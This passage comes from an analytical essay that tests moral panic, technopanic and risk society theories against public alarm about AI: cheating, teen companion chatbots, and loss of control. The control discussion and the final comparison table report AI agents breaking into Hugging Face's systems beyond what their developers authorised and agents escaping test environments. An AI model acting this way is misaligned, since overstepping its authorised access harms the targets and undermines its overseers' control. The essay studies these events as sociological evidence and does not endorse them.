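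Garland warns against attributing to panic what may have been a rational reaction to an underlying problem, and admits that the two are often hard to tell apart. The EU's AI Act shows the difficulty. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT and before Pew's first survey on this question, so the alarm of 2023 cannot have caused the proposal. But negotiators wrote most of its rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. They may have done so out of fear, or because they noticed that the original draft hardly covered a kind of system that millions of people were now using.

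Norms have changed as well as laws. A novelist can now lose a book deal over suspected AI use, which would have made no sense to a publisher in 2021. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Americans under 30 who feel more excited than concerned about AI fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026. If attitudes formed at that age last, they may be a more durable legacy than the institutes.

### Alarms that never start

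Some issues seem to have everything a panic needs and never produce one. In *Failure to Launch*, Jenkins (2009) examines child pornography on the internet, a new menace with extremely vulnerable victims that, in his view, met almost no social response. He attributes much of this to technology. Police knew little about how the traders hid themselves, so they interpreted what they found as familiar kinds of crime, and the politicians and journalists who relied on them did not learn about the new kind. Jenkins adds that small-scale criminals produce panics more readily than large-scale or well-connected ones.

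*The Strange Case of the Moral Panic That Didn't Bark*, a blog post from 2008, reprints Jenkins's abstract and asks whether he lives on a different planet. It cites a *Time* magazine cover and two American laws of the 1990s, the Communications Decency Act and the Child Online Protection Act. The post is right that there was plenty of alarm about sex and the internet. But both laws were mainly meant to stop children from seeing pornography, not to catch people who traded images of abused children. If anything, they support Jenkins, because the alarm focused on a problem that legislators could understand and passed over the hidden trade.

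Fear of losing control of AI was a failed alarm of this kind for decades. Turing, Wiener and Good had described the danger in terms anyone could find frightening, but few reporters had the technical knowledge to judge whether they were right, and there was no machine to photograph. Jenkins expected such failures to become common as public issues came to depend on information technology and biotechnology. He predicted that interest groups would play on public fears in peripheral ways and seldom address the substance.

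His prediction fits some of the concern about AI, such as posters about killer robots, which have little to do with the technical reasons why researchers worry about control. It fits the summer of 2026 less well, because agents that break into another company's computers are close to what researchers worry about and easy to describe in a headline. His remark about small criminals fits the students accused of cheating but not the alarm about OpenAI and Anthropic, which are very well connected.

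Jenkins's case also affects how to read the low levels of concern at the start of Pew's series. The police he describes were calm because they did not understand what they were seeing. In December 2022, 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and most Americans had never used a chatbot. Their relative calm is no better evidence of how dangerous AI is than their later worry.

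## Technopanic: the theory adapted to new technologies

Jenkins studied a danger that the police missed because they did not understand the technology behind it. Other writers have adapted moral panic theory to study the opposite mistake, in which people who don't understand a new technology blame it for too much. Some of them have since applied the adapted theory to AI.

### From comics to MySpace

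The Danish media scholar Kirsten Drotner coined the term "media panic" for the highly emotional debates that follow the arrival of a new medium, such as film or computer games. She kept several parts of Cohen's model. The media start and spread the alarm, people split over whether the medium is good or bad, and moral entrepreneurs with a stake in the outcome lead the campaign. But the alarm is about a medium rather than a group of people, and young people are seen mainly as the medium's victims. In the 1950s, for example, the American psychiatrist Fredric Wertham claimed in *Seduction of the Innocent* that crime comics led children into violence. Publishers responded with a code that drastically limited what they could print. On this view, the cycle repeats, and an old medium becomes respectable once critics have moved on to a newer one.

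Alice Marwick coined "technopanic" in *To Catch a Predator?* (2008) for a moral panic over contemporary technology. She compared two American alarms, one in the mid-1990s about pornography on the internet and one a decade later about sexual predators on MySpace, a social network popular with teenagers. Her sources were newspapers, television news and records of congressional debates. She concluded that in a technopanic, people focus on new media, treat young people's use of them as a kind of sickness, and try to control either the young or the companies that make the products. The MySpace alarm also had a classic folk devil, the online predator.

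Both alarms drew on dubious numbers. Technology Liberation Front's *Technopanics and the Great Social Networking Scare* (2008) reports that *Time* magazine repeated a claim that 83.5% of images online were pornographic. Scholars debunked it immediately, but Congress still passed the Communications Decency Act, much of which the Supreme Court later struck down. During the MySpace alarm, according to Cassell and Cramer (2015), the television programme *Dateline NBC* quoted law enforcement officials who estimated that 50,000 predators were online at any moment. This estimate is doubtful because three separate counts are unlikely to have all come to 50,000, yet campaigners had used the same number for children abducted by strangers in the 1980s, and officials had used it for trafficking victims around 2000.

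Marwick accepts that both alarms grew out of legitimate concerns, and says that the extent of the harm is not her main interest. Yet she calls the proposed laws an extraordinary response and doubts that predators on MySpace were a socially significant problem. Both judgements depend on how much harm there was, so she faces the same difficulty that Woolgar and Pawluch found in other studies of social problems.

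Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who favours light regulation, took up Marwick's term within weeks and later broadened it considerably. In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013), he also applied it to fears about privacy and computer security, which may not involve young people.

| Account | What people fear | Role of the young | Who is to blame | Usual demand |
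|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | A group's conduct | Offenders, in his main case | The folk devil | Tougher policing and laws |
| Drotner | A new medium | Victims | The medium | Restrict its content |
| Marwick | New uses of computers | Victims or offenders | Predators, young users or companies | Control young users or companies |
| Thierer | Any information technology | Often victims, but not always | The technology and its makers | Ban or regulate it in advance |

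The main thing Thierer drops is the human folk devil. For him, a true panic is an effort to demonise and then control some content or technology. His version could therefore include fear of the year 2000 computer bug, which Goode and Ben-Yehuda excluded. He also sides with inventors and companies whose products legislators want to restrict, whereas Cohen and Young tended to side with the young people whom magistrates punished.

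### From fear appeal to regulation

Thierer begins with the fear appeal, a form of argument he takes from the philosopher Douglas Walton. The speaker describes a frightening situation, claims that some action will bring it about, and concludes that people should not take that action. In Thierer's example, critics say that violent video games will make children violent, so children should not play them. He objects that the evidence for the link may be weak, that other influences such as family life may explain the violence, that children react differently to the same game, and that parents have alternatives to a ban.

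The next step is threat inflation, in which elites make a threat seem greater than a disinterested analysis would support. The term comes from the study of foreign policy. Researchers, journalists and politicians then reinforce one another. A researcher who finds harm gets publicity and perhaps a grant, a journalist who reports it attracts anxious readers, and a politician can show concern by proposing a law.

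The last step is regulation based on the precautionary principle, which Thierer defines as barring an innovation until its developers prove it harmless. Nobody can prove that a product will never cause harm, so this rule would forbid almost everything. It would also prevent learning by trial and error, so older dangers would persist because nobody could test safer replacements. However, this is the strictest version of the principle. Under the weaker version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious environmental damage.

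Gmail, Google's email service, is one of his main examples. In 2004 it offered a gigabyte of storage when its leading rival offered less than ten megabytes, and Google funded it with advertisements chosen by scanning users' messages. Privacy campaigners tried to stop the scanning, but legislators did not act, and by mid-2012 about 425 million people were using the service. Its popularity is good evidence that a ban would have deprived people of something they valued. It does not prove the campaigners wrong about privacy, and in 2017 Google itself announced that it would stop scanning messages to personalise advertisements.

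A fear appeal is only as good as the evidence for its causal claim, so Thierer is too quick to call fear appeals fallacies. A doctor who tells a patient that smoking causes cancer is making a fear appeal, and it is a good argument because smoking does cause cancer. Thierer's own case against regulation is also a fear appeal. He warns that precautionary laws will cause a frightening loss of progress and concludes that legislators should not pass them.

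### Thierer on AI

Thierer applied his theory to AI in an April 2023 post about the previous month's pause letter, in the *Technopanics & the Precautionary Principle* section of the blog Technology Liberation Front. In a longer treatment a year later, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) call 2023 and early 2024 "banner years" for technopanics about AI. They list signs that a piece of writing belongs to the panic, including quasi-religious language, references to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and silence about what those controls would cost.

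Some of their examples fit these signs very well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal *American Affairs*, called for a "Butlerian Jihad", named after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues worry that such writing influences legislators. They report that American state legislators had introduced more than 90 AI bills by mid-2023 and nearly 600 by April 2024. But these totals include every kind of AI bill, such as bans on faked sexual images, which a legislator could propose without having read anything about extinction.

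Thierer, in his testimony to the House hearing *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, was more concerned with existing rules than with frightening articles. He said that American developers risked being caught between European regulation and a growing number of state and local mandates. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises the rule he has long defended, that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, while targeted laws deal with specific abuses. This rule works well for harms that appear early and are correctable, but it gives little protection against a harm that appears late and is irreversible.

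### Three studies of panic about AI

Academic studies have applied the theory to AI in very different ways. *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026), an article in *AI & Society*, reviews existing research on employment, education and ethics, and collects no new data. It finds little support for the claim that AI will inevitably cause mass redundancy. Trials show that AI raises productivity on routine office tasks, especially for less experienced workers, but the effect on jobs and wages depends on how employers and governments respond.

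The article is less successful at separating panic from justified concern. Its main table contrasts AI as a moral panic with AI as a challenge, but many of the same problems appear in both columns. The panic column includes facial recognition that misidentifies people by race, although the article later cites audits that found such errors. The challenge column mostly adds remedies, such as fairer algorithms, but a concern is not exaggerated just because the person raising it has no solution. The article also calls the fear of extinction "clearly exaggerated" without testing that claim.

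*The Digital Construction of Artificial Intelligence as a Crime Threat* (2026), a conference paper, examines comments on a YouTube video, "Can Artificial Intelligence Commit Crimes?" The researchers removed 56 of the 229 comments as irrelevant and coded the other 173 under five headings: threat perception, folk devil, concern, solution development and subsidence. They placed 45 comments under folk devil and 50 under subsidence. In 33 comments, people blamed programmers, users or companies for AI crime, which suggests that viewers who assigned blame usually blamed humans.

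Coding of this kind finds the themes the researchers decided to look for. It cannot show whether the commenters' fear was out of proportion, because it includes no estimate of AI crime to compare it with. The video's title also invited people to discuss crime. According to the abstract, 29% of the comments, or 30, treated AI as a threat, but 30 is only 17% of 173. In Cohen's model, subsidence happens over time, but here it means that people opposed the alarm, usually with a joke, while others were expressing it. This is better evidence of disagreement among viewers than of a panic ending.

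In *Between Promise and Peril*, the religion scholar Scharnick-Udemans (2023) examines the stories people hear about AI, using two films and a selection of technology headlines. In *M3GAN*, a robot doll built as a companion for a bereaved girl begins to kill people who threaten her. In *Wifelike*, a company sells artificial wives to rich men, and one of the wives eventually leads a rebellion. The headlines ask, for example, whether an affair with a chatbot is adultery. Scharnick-Udemans suggests that such material may mark the "embryonic phase" of a moral panic, but adds that AI's risks deserve attention.

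Her reading shows which frightening images were in circulation, but without evidence about audiences it can't show that the images frightened anyone. People go to a horror film expecting to be scared, and may leave with the same opinion of chatbots. Her most interesting example may be *M3GAN*, a film about an AI companion that kills people, because companies were soon offering AI companions to teenagers.

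### Chatbots in schools

The alarm about chatbots in schools closely fits Marwick's account. The technology was new, adults treated students' use of it as misconduct, and some authorities tried to block it. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite two headlines from the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, one announcing the death of the college essay and the other reporting that New York City schools had blocked ChatGPT. The city reversed its decision in May 2023, and its schools chancellor, David Banks, admitted that "knee-jerk fear" had led it to overlook the technology's potential.

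The best early evidence of overreaction comes from surveys of American high school students by Victor Lee, Denise Pope and colleagues at Stanford University. Before ChatGPT, 60% to 70% of students admitted to some form of cheating in the previous month. In 2023 the proportion was about the same or slightly lower. Students may have switched methods, and the share of American teenagers who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork rose from 13% in 2023 to 26% in 2024, according to the Pew Research Center. But the surveys are evidence against the idea that ChatGPT immediately led honest students to cheat.

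The evidence that chatbots can interfere with learning is stronger. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey, some of whom practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot. Those students solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17% worse in a later exam taken without help. Another group used a version designed to give hints instead of answers. They did even better in practice and scored about as well in the exam as students who had never had a chatbot.

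The experiment gives reason to worry about one way of using chatbots, but it counts against a general ban. *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* reaches a similar view from other research. Older tutoring software often improved learning, and in early studies chatbots helped weaker students most when teachers structured the activity. So the 2023 blocks were probably an overreaction, though the fear behind them was partly right. Many teachers worried that students would stop thinking for themselves, and something like that happened in Bastani's experiment.

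### AI companions for teenagers

AI companions are chatbots that act as a friend, romantic partner or fictional character. Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in 2025 and found that 72% had tried a companion and 52% used one regularly. Alarm grew after several teenagers died by suicide. Megan Garcia sued the company Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, a general chatbot he had come to confide in.

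These cases give legislators and companies a serious reason to investigate, but they can't show how often companions cause harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate includes people the chatbot may have helped, so it doesn't measure how many it harmed.

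Experiments on adults have had mixed results. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In a four-week trial of 981 people by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, participants who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. They chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Neither study shows how years of use affect young teenagers.

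The reaction again looks like a technopanic because it focuses on children and on restricting the product. In October 2025 two senators proposed banning AI companions for minors, and the following month Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. California's narrower law requires companies to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to a machine. A complete ban goes further than the evidence supports, since it would also affect teenagers who use companions harmlessly.

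An important difference from the MySpace alarm is that the company behind an AI companion trains the system that talks to the child. Predators on MySpace were strangers using the site, so blocking it was an indirect way to stop them. A companion's maker can test how the system responds to a distressed child before releasing it. Parents who blame the company are therefore not necessarily scapegoating a neutral medium. They also treat teenagers as victims, whereas adults worried about AI in schools often treat them as cheats.

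### Loss of control

Fear of losing control of AI has much less in common with a media panic. People with this fear want to restrict AI companies, and their concern is not what children see or how they behave. Of Marwick's three features, only the demand for control is clearly present. Thierer's broader definition covers this fear because it requires only an intense response to a technology. But read literally, the definition would also cover an intense response to a real danger.

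The warning signs that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues list do not solve this problem, because they describe a style of writing. The 2023 statement on extinction has no religious language, no film references and no call for sweeping controls. Listing an argument as extreme rhetoric also does not answer it. One of their examples is Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, who wrote that superintelligence might destroy humanity because it was competent and had the wrong goals, without being evil or conscious. That is a claim about how such systems would behave, and its tone does not determine whether it is true.

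Their argument is stronger when they question what signatures on open letters mean. They cite a study by Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, who interviewed early signatories of the pause letter. Most of them did not expect the apocalypse described in parts of the letter, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi disagreed with almost every line. Newspaper readers who assumed that every signatory saw a danger of extinction would have greatly overestimated how much the signatories agreed.

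Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also say that the reaction to AI is unprecedented. Critics accused Facebook of spreading disinformation and harming children's mental health, but not of endangering the human race, and its founder never warned that it might. This weakens the case for treating concern about AI as a repeat of earlier technology panics, as does the persistence of that concern. Thierer suggested in 2013 that technology panics might be getting shorter and milder as new products displaced old worries, but concern about AI among American adults barely changed between 2023 and 2026.

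Thierer's comparison of hammers and uranium is the part of his paper most useful for this fear. He describes four responses to a risky technology: prohibit it, regulate it in advance, help people become resilient to its harms, or let them adapt. Societies let people adapt to hammers, which sometimes break fingers, but most governments forbid private citizens to possess uranium. He accepts that the ban may be right because the possible harm is catastrophic. He also quotes the journalist Tim Harford as saying that people can adapt only if they are confident they can bear the consequences of failure.

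People who think AI could escape human control place it closer to uranium, while those who expect companies to notice and correct failures as they occur place it closer to hammers. The hacking by AI agents in 2026 partly supports both views, because the agents went beyond what their developers had authorised, but the developers were able to stop them and suspend further work. Choosing between the two views requires evidence about how capable future systems will be and whether developers can control them, and the history of comic books cannot provide that evidence.

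### When every technology has its panic

The main criticism of the technopanic idea is that it applies too broadly. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, uses Cohen to describe a recurring pattern in which people greet a new technology with wonder, then fear, then legislation. His examples run from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT. But if people react this way to every new technology, their reaction isn't evidence of which technologies are safe.

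Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 100 new technologies are seriously dangerous. If people panic about all 100, the chance that an alarm is justified is 10%, the same as the share of all the technologies that are dangerous. If people panic about all the dangerous technologies and only half of the harmless ones, there are 55 alarms and the chance rises to 18%. In neither case is a technology that causes alarm less likely to be dangerous than the average one. The reason for scepticism is that only 10% of the technologies are dangerous, a figure that comes from counting them and does not depend on a theory of panic.

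That count depends on which cases are included. Thierer names dime novels, comics, films, music and video games, which are all media. Leaded petrol would be a different kind of precedent. In October 1924, five workers died after exposure to the lead additive at a refinery in New Jersey. Newspapers wrote about "loony gas", and New York City banned the fuel. In 1926, a federal committee found no good grounds for prohibition, sales resumed, and the alarm faded. The episode had the sensational headlines, hasty bans and quick decline of a technopanic, but lead from petrol went on to damage children's health for decades.

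Defenders of the idea have two replies. The first is that "technopanic" describes a reaction and leaves open whether the technology is dangerous. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues say the label does not mean AI is harmless, and Dickinson accepts that new laws are sometimes sensible. This position is consistent, but it means that a critic who has shown that people are panicking about AI still has to show that those people's fears are mistaken.

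The second reply is that history justifies asking for evidence before passing a law, even if it can't settle a particular case. Thierer recommends that legislators define the problem, consider legal and economic constraints, look for less restrictive remedies and evaluate the actual outcomes. This advice is sensible for chatbots in schools, where a bad policy can be reversed after a term and researchers can compare exam results. It also suits many rules for AI companions, though a mistake there can lead to a death. For loss of control, legislators could follow the first three steps, but if the worst fears were correct, nobody would be able to evaluate the outcomes.

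## The risk society alternative

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck developed a theory about hazards that are hard to manage by trial and error. His book *Risk Society* came out in German in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and in English in 1992. He used the term "risk society" for a society preoccupied with hazards that its own science and industry produce. Some sociologists think his theory explains much modern alarm better than moral panic theory does, because people who fear radiation or climate change have no group like the Mods and Rockers to condemn.

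### Hazards that need an expert to find them

Beck thought that politics in industrial societies used to centre on sharing out goods such as wealth, employment and health care. Mythen (2005) explains in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?* that Beck believed disputes over "social bads", such as environmental damage, were displacing disputes over these goods. On this view, workers' arguments with factory owners about wages were giving way to arguments among people living near a chemical plant about who has to put up with its waste.

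These bads are unintended side effects, such as radiation from a power station, and they cross borders. Jackson and Everts (2010) quote Beck's description of pollutants as "stowaways of normal consumption" that travel on the wind and in the water. The West learned of the Chernobyl accident on 28 April 1986 because a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away. The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening.

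After the Chernobyl accident, rain carried radioactive caesium onto hill farms in Wales and Cumbria. Farmers could not see, smell or taste it, so they needed government scientists to tell them whether they could sell their sheep. In June 1986 the government banned farmers in the affected areas from moving or slaughtering sheep for three weeks. Its scientists had based that period on what they knew of clay soils, which lock caesium away, but grass on upland peat keeps absorbing it. The last restrictions ended in 2012. Brian Wynne, a sociologist who interviewed the Cumbrian farmers, found that many had stopped trusting the scientists, although they had no other way to detect the caesium.

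Beck also thought a risk society begins where private insurance ends. In the 1950s, American insurers would cover a nuclear reactor for no more than $60 million. Congress had to limit the owners' liability and promise up to $500 million of public money before companies would build many reactors.

Beck treats risk as more than a probability. In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* (2009), he calls it a relation between someone who makes a decision and others who suffer the consequences and cannot easily defend themselves. The Cumbrian farmers, for example, had no say in how Soviet engineers ran a reactor.

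### Ungar's comparison

The Canadian sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in *Moral panic versus the risk society* (2001) that hazards of this kind were changing what people feared and how the fear spread. Cavanagh, in *Taxonomies of anxiety* (2007), and Critcher report the following contrasts.

| | Moral panic | Risk society |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of threat | Local, from a small stock of familiar moral dangers | Global, and tied to scientific questions that are hard to settle |
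| Who raises it | Officials and other powerful groups | Often ordinary people and social movements |
| Who takes the blame | A folk devil | One institution after another |
| Who controls the story | Officials and experts, who define the problem | Nobody for long, because experts conflict and the public distrusts officials |
| How events set off alarm | People exaggerate something that has happened | People take an event as a sign of something worse to come |
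| Remedy | Apparently available | No definitive solution |

Ungar described the "roulette dynamics" of blame. After a nuclear accident, for example, the regulator may blame the operator, who blames the manufacturer, who blames the regulator for approving the design. Cavanagh adds that blame often falls on a large organisation's routine practices, and no particular person looks wicked. In Ungar's study of fears about nuclear power, the public was hostile to the officials Hall would have expected to define the problem for everyone else.

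Ungar also objected, as Hier (2002) reports in *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm*, that researchers who found no vigilantes, boycotts or protests used news coverage or new laws as evidence of public concern. Journalists and legislators produce those, so neither shows what the public feels. Hier accepts that researchers often do this but thinks the criticism is incomplete without an account of how media stories affect their audiences. Researchers studying concern about AI have less need for such indirect evidence, because pollsters have asked the public directly and some people have protested.

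Ungar's most important disagreement with panic researchers is about exaggeration. A sociologist can show that newspapers exaggerated the fights at Clacton by comparing the headlines with the arrests and the damage, but can't make that comparison for a hazard that lies mostly in the future. Cavanagh finds two arguments here. Ungar's is that the scientific claims contradict one another and nobody can resolve them. The other, which Beck makes more explicitly, is that a risk exists only in public discussion of it, since by definition the disaster has not happened.

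The first argument is good, but people can be uncertain about one question and still have a firm answer to another. Nobody in 1986 knew when the Cumbrian grass would be safe, yet anyone with the right instrument could measure the caesium in a particular sheep. The second argument is much weaker. A reactor with a cracked pipe is more likely to fail than a sound one, whether or not a newspaper mentions it, and an engineer can inspect the pipe before there are any victims. Ungar therefore gives researchers a reason not to begin by looking for exaggeration, but he doesn't show that every level of fear is equally sensible.

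### Cavanagh and Hier reply

Cavanagh applied Ungar's contrasts to British newspaper coverage of the internet, mainly between 1995 and 2000, and found features of both moral panic and the risk society in the same alarm. The paedophile lurking in a chatroom was clearly a folk devil. But in August 1996 the *Observer* accused a company director whose firm gave access to illegal photographs, and the *Telegraph* blamed countries such as the Netherlands and Sweden for letting the material circulate. Journalists raised the subject first, police and ministers then dominated the coverage, and pressure groups became prominent later. The language was also mixed, as articles that described horrifying crimes cited probabilities too, such as the finding that one in ten children aged nine to sixteen had met somebody in person after an online encounter.

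She concludes that "risk" and "moral panic" are two ways of framing social anxieties, and that neither replaces the other. Her example was bound to fit Ungar's argument poorly, because any alarm about child abuse will have a folk devil. It still shows that an analyst should apply his contrasts to each part of an alarm separately, since the same newspaper reader can condemn an abuser and distrust an internet company for different reasons.

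Cavanagh also suggests that alarms about technology last because technical remedies tend to raise new technical worries. When parents install filtering software, they discover more pornography than they knew about, and other people begin to worry about surveillance. Universities had a similar experience with software marketed as able to detect AI writing, which produced more suspects and then a second controversy about false accusations.

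Sean Hier replied to Ungar in 2003 that risk and morality were converging. According to Critcher, Hier expected a risk society to produce more moral panics, contrary to Ungar. *Moral Panic and Social Theory* (Rohloff and Wright 2010) explains the mechanism with Hier's example of drinking. Governments ask each person to manage a risk by drinking responsibly. That advice depends on the figure of the drunk driver, the harmful other whom nobody wants to become. The emphasis is usually on self-control, but when that seems to have failed, attention turns to identifiable offenders and to coercion. Hier regards those moments as moral panics.

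On this account, the folk devils of the risk society are people who did not manage their risks. This describes worry about cheating with AI well. A university tells all its students to use AI responsibly, and the advice has force because everybody knows what a cheat is. A lecturer who decides the advice has failed starts looking for individual cheats.

Rohloff and Wright report Critcher's objection that Hier's approach could cover almost any topic. Health campaigners also ask people to manage the risk of obesity, but their campaigns rarely lead anyone to call overweight people evil. Critcher expects a panic only where people see a threat to basic values and believe a remedy exists, as with child sexual abuse or violent crime. Cheating arguably meets both conditions, but losing control of AI probably fails the second, since the people most afraid of it often say that nobody yet knows how to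 prevent it.

### Climate change as a test case

Climate change has most of the features in Ungar's risk column, so it tests how widely panic theory can apply. The sociologist Amanda Rohloff tried to apply the theory to it, using the work of Norbert Elias. Elias read etiquette books from several centuries and argued that Western Europeans had gradually come to restrain their own behaviour where others had once forced them to. He called this a civilising process, a technical term that he did not intend as praise.

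Rohloff and Wright describe a classic moral panic as a short, partial reversal of this process. People believe that danger is rising and that the state cannot contain it, lose sympathy for the folk devil, and accept treatment they would normally find barbaric. Vigilante attacks during panics about paedophiles are an example.

Rohloff (2011), in *Shifting the focus?*, thinks this fits only some cases. Others look more like "civilising offensives", in which people who consider themselves civilised try to improve the conduct of others. Such a campaign can be cruel even when it is well-meant, as when Australian authorities took Aboriginal children from their families to bring them up like Europeans. A gentler campaign can also aim at the campaigners' own habits, as when a guide urges its readers to fly less and turn down the heating.

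Rohloff redefined moral panic to include climate change. Smoczyński (2016), in *Mapping New Research Directions in the Sociology of Moral Panic*, quotes the new definition as a heightened campaign or sense of concern in which people think that the regulation of their own or others' behaviour is failing, or that only a drastic change in it will avert a crisis. Rohloff (2013), in *Moral panics as civilising and decivilising processes?*, states that this definition does not presuppose an overreaction. It doesn't require a folk devil either, and Smoczyński lists global warming among the panics that had none.

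Rohloff's doctoral thesis, *Climate change, moral panic, and civilization* (Rohloff, 2012), has the advantage of studying short panics together with long-term change. Scientists had worked on global warming for decades before the alarm of 1988, and a researcher who began with that summer's headlines would miss most of the explanation. The same is true of AI, which Turing and Wiener wrote about long before ChatGPT. Rohloff and Wright also advise researchers to study a reaction before judging it, which would have helped panic researchers avoid some of their worst habits.

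But the new definition no longer separates panics from successful reforms. The 2023 pause letter demanded a drastic change to avert a crisis, so it qualifies whether its signatories were right or wrong. The campaign for compulsory seat belts also qualifies. Few people who hear climate change called a "moral panic" will understand that the speaker has left open whether the fear is justified. A different name for the same concept would cause less confusion. In *Between Moral and Climate Crisis*, Ruiu and Ragnedda return to the two older models and use both to interpret research on media coverage of the climate.

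### Placing AI on the table

Fear of losing control of AI and outrage about cheating or companion chatbots fall mostly into different columns.

| | Loss of control | Cheating and companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of threat | Technical: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 | Familiar: a headline soon after ChatGPT's release announced the death of the college essay |
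| Who raises it | Specialists: more than 1,200 laboratory employees signed the July 2026 letter | Authorities and parents: New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT within weeks |
| Who takes the blame | It moves: critics accuse the companies, and companies point to China | It settles: on a student whose essay a detector flags, or on Character.AI, which a bereaved mother sued |
| Who controls the story | Nobody: Trump called the danger a hoax, while von der Leyen supported a slower pace | Often an institution: a lecturer can demand that a student prove her innocence |
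| How events set off alarm | As a warning: after the July attack, OpenAI paused some training | As typical: after several suicides, two senators proposed banning companions for all minors |
| Remedy | Unproven: the 2025 statement asked for a ban until scientists agreed that superintelligence could be safe | Apparently available: Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s |

The concerns in the right-hand column also have the symptomatic quality that Garland looks for in a moral panic, since a copied essay can be taken as a sign of a generation in decline. An AI agent that escapes its test environment is taken as a sign of what later, more capable agents may do, which is a prediction about machines and has little to do with anyone's character. Companion chatbots fit the panic column less neatly than cheating does, because the parents are blaming a rich company for how its product behaves.

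Loss of control fits Ungar's contrasts better than Beck's original idea. Radiation is a side effect of making electricity, whereas this danger would come from the product itself. Beck's point about the senses does apply, because a user can't tell from a polite reply whether a system would cheat when nobody was checking, and has to rely on people who run tests. The evidence on insurance is mixed. Since January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, but Munich Re has sold cover against AI failures since 2018. Both the exclusions and the cover deal with ordinary commercial claims, and no insurer could pay out after human extinction.

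Worry about jobs belongs to the older disputes over income that Beck thought were becoming less central. Data centres do distribute bads, but these are local, and residents can often see and hear them. Beck wrote that smog is democratic, meaning that pollution eventually reaches the rich too. But the fumes from xAI's gas turbines reached mainly Black neighbourhoods in south-west Memphis, while the company's investors could live elsewhere.

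### Makers who warn and culprits with names

AI fits worst in the row about who raises the alarm. Ungar expected pressure from below, and in panic theory, officials or campaigners condemn somebody else. But some of the loudest warnings about advanced AI come from the people building it. Ungar's contrast was already too simple, because experts had started risk alarms before. For example, the NASA climate scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in June 1988 that global warming had begun.

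Amodei and Altman have called for a slower pace, whereas the manufacturers of earlier hazards usually played down the danger. Exxon's own scientists forecast global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, while the company spent years emphasising doubt in public. But Amodei and Altman are both the decision-makers in the relation Beck describes and among the experts everybody else depends on. A Cumbrian farmer at least got his readings from scientists who did not own the reactor, while someone who wants to know how dangerous the newest AI system is has to rely heavily on the company that sells it.

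Some harms from AI also have obvious culprits. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Investigators traced it to Steve Kramer, a political consultant, who admitted commissioning it. A federal regulator fined him $6 million, though a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. The telephone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI itself established that its agents were responsible.

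Beck used the phrase "organised irresponsibility" for systems in which so many people contribute to a hazard that nobody has to answer for it. The phrase could describe a future loss of control, to which rival laboratories, chip makers, investors and governments would all have contributed, but it fits a fraudulent telephone call very poorly. Calling all of AI a risk society problem would therefore help some companies and individuals avoid blame they deserve.

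### A kind of hazard, of unknown size

Two older alarms show that a hazard can fit Beck's category whether the danger is large or small. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. In the 1990s Europeans became alarmed about genetically modified food. Both hazards were industrial by-products that crossed borders and that ordinary people could not detect without a laboratory. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to restrict the gases two years later. A 2016 review by the American National Academies found no good evidence that eating genetically modified food had harmed anyone's health. AI could resemble the ozone case in every row of Ungar's table and still do little harm, as is apparently true of genetically modified food.

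Beck recognised the difficulty. In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, he reduces precaution to a calculation, "spend a cent today, save a Euro tomorrow", and adds that this assumes the threat really exists. If the cent were certain to prevent the loss, spending it would save money on average whenever the chance of losing the euro was above one in a hundred. If the precaution worked only half the time, the chance would have to be above two in a hundred. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand should keep the cent, and she cannot learn from Beck's description of the hazard whether her estimate is too low.

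## Can anyone show that concern about AI is excessive?

Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criterion of disproportionality compares concern with objective harm, so anyone who says that concern about AI is excessive needs some idea of how likely the feared harm is.

Harm and concern are measured in different units. Harm might mean deaths, lost wages or gallons of water, while concern might mean the share of adults who are worried, months of headlines or a new law. Cohen asks whether the size of a reaction means its intensity, its duration or how far it spreads. The answer matters for AI because in 2026 most Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but few voters ranked AI among their top issues. Roughly the same public could therefore seem hysterical to a critic citing the first result and complacent to a campaigner citing the second.

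### Checking claims instead of measuring fear

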